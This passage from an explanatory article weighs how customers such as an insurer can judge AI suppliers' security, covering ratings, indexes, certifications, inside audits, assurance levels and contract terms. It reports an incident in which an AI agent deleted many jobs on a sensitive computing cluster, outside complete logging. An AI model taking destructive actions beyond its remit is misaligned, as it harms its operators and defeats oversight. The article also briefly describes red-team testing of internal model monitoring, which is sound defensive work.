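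| Certification run by the industry | Outside assessors | Medium to low | Weak incentive to join |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Low | Uneven practice across companies |

These ratings are judgements based on interviews and on seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Mitch and colleagues expect only the first approach to produce defences against states, because the other three are voluntary and strict requirements would drive some companies away. That reasoning is convincing for a developer whose stolen model could endanger the public, but certification may be enough for a supplier that hosts an ordinary model for an insurer.

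### Four ways to judge an organisation

A customer who can't wait for a law can look at four kinds of judgement, which differ mainly in how much the person judging can see:

| Method | What the assessor can see | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rating | Servers and settings visible from the internet | Blames a company for someone else's server, or misses everything internal |
| Public index | Published policies, reports and survey answers | Rewards good documents more than good security |
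| Certification | Records and interviews within an agreed scope | Leaves out the system the customer cares about |
| Audit with inside access | Internal systems, logs and staff | Depends on the auditor's independence and on what the company reveals |

*Outside ratings.* Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan the internet and sell the results as a rating for each organisation. A customer can compare 50 suppliers in an afternoon without asking their permission. The ratings help customers spot neglect, since a company that leaves old software exposed may be careless elsewhere too.

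Working out who owns a server is difficult, especially when the company being rated provides hosting. Suppose a rating company attributes 400 internet addresses to a model supplier and finds outdated software on 12 of them, or 3 percent. If the supplier rents 60 of those addresses to customers, who run 9 of the 12 outdated servers, the supplier itself has outdated software on 3 of its remaining 340 addresses, or 0.9 percent. The insurer should send the findings to the supplier and ask which servers are its own. Even a perfect rating would not show whether the supplier's programmers copy customers' prompts into a test folder.

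*Public indexes.* The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades leading developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The 2025 editions covered six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, but none was specifically about the security of model weights or customers' data. An insurer could use the index to learn how openly a developer discusses its risks, but a good overall grade doesn't mean that the developer would keep claim files secure.

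Indexes also have trouble scoring failures that companies disclose themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors had run for eleven months without filters that should have blocked dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A panel could lower Anthropic's score for the failure or raise it for the disclosure, but it would not know about the same fault at a company that had kept quiet.

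The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI, a public register based on its AI Controls Matrix. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire. The second level also involves certification to ISO/IEC 42001 by an outside auditor. A buyer who sees only the name "STAR" can't tell whether an outside auditor has examined the company or it has only assessed itself.

The scope of a certificate matters as much as the standard. A supplier might certify the service that handles customer requests but leave out the research machines where staff experiment with copies of those requests. The wording of a supplier's claims also matters. In February, Anthropic said it had "attempted to broadly align" its weight-security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. That statement describes how the company designed the programme but does not give an auditor's opinion that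 it works. A customer who wants such an opinion has to ask for the certificate or report.

*Audits with inside access.* An auditor inside the company can see faults that the other three methods miss. According to the practitioner's reading of Anthropic's August report, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models. The tester found several new vulnerabilities that a scan of Anthropic's website could not have revealed, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

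Access isn't enough for an auditor if no records exist. The same report describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters. AI use by the employee who started the agent wasn't logged, and the monitoring didn't cover the agent's helpers. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it. An auditor would lack the same records, so auditors should first check which people and systems the logs leave out.

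### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a system in *Frontier AI Auditing* that would give outside auditors secure access to information a developer doesn't publish. The auditors would check whether the developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards.

The proposal grades the audits themselves on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

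Suppose a developer claims that only 30 people can copy its weights. In a limited audit, the auditor might receive a list of 30 names and check it against the access settings on one day. A more demanding auditor would export the settings personally, look for indirect routes to the weights, such as backup accounts, and return unannounced. To guard against deception, the auditor would also need records that the developer can't secretly alter, such as logs sent directly to a system outside its control.

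A security level describes how strong the protection is, and an assurance level describes how much reason there is to believe that description. A customer comparing two suppliers needs both, because a company could have strong protection that nobody has checked, or weak protection that an auditor has documented thoroughly. The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic give a security level with little assurance, if Anthropic is right that the assessors had no inside access.

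### Objections to inside audits

An audit by five people who each work 60 days at 1,200 euros a day would cost 360,000 euros, not counting the time of the staff who answer their questions. A leading developer can afford that, but it would be 18 percent of revenue for a small hosting company that takes in 2 million euros a year. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. The hosting company could start with an audit of only the system that stores customers' prompts, which would cost far less but leave the rest of the company unexamined.

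A detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls for its weights but withholds caveats on six, without saying which. Readers can't tell whether a caveat is trivial or makes a control nearly useless. An auditor could read all ten and publish only a conclusion about each. The public would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but that is better than trusting the company's judgement of itself. The auditor should at least state what the company refused to show.

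An auditor that the developer chooses and pays is not fully independent, because it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the auditor instead, and companies could change auditors every few years. Neither measure fully solves the problem in a small field, where the same specialists may write the standards, advise the companies and carry out the audits. For example, Dan Lahav co-wrote RAND's scale and runs Irregular, an AI security company. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but auditors should declare such connections to readers.

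Every auditor or other outsider with access gives attackers another person to bribe and another laptop to steal. Anthropic has already had trouble with outsiders who had legitimate access to a related system. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. One of these, Mythos Preview, was reachable for about two weeks, but nobody accessed its weights.

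This is the strongest of the four objections, because an audit that leaked the weights would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. But auditors rarely need the weights. An auditor can check who is able to copy them by reading the access settings and logs on the company's own machines, through a temporary account that the company monitors. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to its weights, and the same rule could apply to auditors. The auditor's notes remain a risk because they describe every weakness found, so they need the same protection as a penetration tester's report.

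### When compliance becomes box-ticking

A fixed list of requirements makes companies comparable, but it also shows them the minimum they must do to pass. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained lists of required controls, which the company later dropped because it found them "overly rigid". That reason is fair, since a list can force a company to maintain an outdated control while a new route of attack stays open. But without a list, outsiders have less to check, and a company that sets only broad goals can decide for itself whether it has met them.

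An auditor can keep the list and also test whether each control works. Suppose a developer requires a second person to approve any access to its weights. The developer would pass a checklist that only covers whether the rule exists. But its logs contain 400 requests from three months, all approved, half of them within 20 seconds. As with the insurer's payment approvers, the auditor can submit ten requests that should be refused and count the refusals. If the approvers refuse only two, a thief with one stolen account would probably still get access to the weights.

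A company may also do well only on what auditors test. If auditors always examine approvals for the main copy of the weights, staff will be careful with those approvals and may neglect the backups. Auditors should therefore choose part of the sample without telling the company, and change that part from year to year.

### What a customer can ask for

The insurer is too small to demand a private audit of a leading developer, but it can request documents that the supplier has already prepared for others. They deserve different amounts of trust:

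| Document | What it supports | What to check | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls operated over a period | Dates, exceptions, and controls left to the customer | High within its scope |
| Penetration test report | What testers achieved | Who chose the scope, and whether a retest followed | High for successful attacks, lower for failed ones |
| ISO 27001 or 42001 certificate | An outside auditor accepted the management system | Whether it names the service the insurer rents | Moderate |
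| Incident history | Known failures and repairs | Whether customers learned of them from the supplier or the press | Moderate, since unnoticed breaches are missing |
| Public risk report | What the company says it can't stop | Redactions, and attackers placed out of scope | High for admissions, lower for reassurance |
| Subcontractor list | Where data should go | Whether routing settings match it | Low until tested |
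| Completed questionnaire | What the company says it does | Evidence behind the most important answers | Low |
| Outside rating or index grade | Visible neglect, or openness | Age of the data and who owns the servers | Low as evidence of internal security |

Admissions in a risk report deserve more trust than reassurances because a company gains little by inventing weaknesses. When Anthropic says it can't stop a state with new attack methods, an insurer can believe it without an audit, but a statement that the company can stop every criminal group needs evidence.

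The insurer should read the exceptions in a SOC 2 report before the auditor's overall opinion. An auditor can give a favourable opinion and still record, for example, that 3 of 25 departing employees kept their access for two weeks. If those three could read customers' prompts, that exception matters more to the insurer than 40 controls that worked. The report also lists controls the supplier expects its customers to operate. If the supplier assumes customers remove names and bank details before sending a request, but the insurer sends whole emails, neither is protecting those details.

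The report can also leave a recent period uncovered. If it covers the year to 30 June and the insurer reads it on 7 December, no auditor has examined the last 160 days. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, a short statement that nothing important has changed. The letter is the supplier's own claim, so the insurer should compare it with any breach notices, new subcontractors or model versions since June.

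Suppose two suppliers offer the same model. One has an excellent outside rating and a completed questionnaire, but no audit report. The other has an average rating, a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers the rented service, and a penetration test that found two serious flaws, both since fixed and retested. The insurer should prefer the second supplier, whose flaws are known because someone tested for them. The first has given little evidence of its security beyond the outside rating and its own answers.

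In the contract, the insurer can ask the supplier to report any breach that may involve the insurer's data within 72 hours, to announce new subcontractors 30 days in advance, and to provide each new audit report without being asked. It can also reserve the right to leave without penalty if the supplier refuses. If a supplier won't agree to any of this, the insurer can still use it for the staff handbook search, where a leak would expose only routine information such as the rules on holiday leave, and use another supplier for the claim files.
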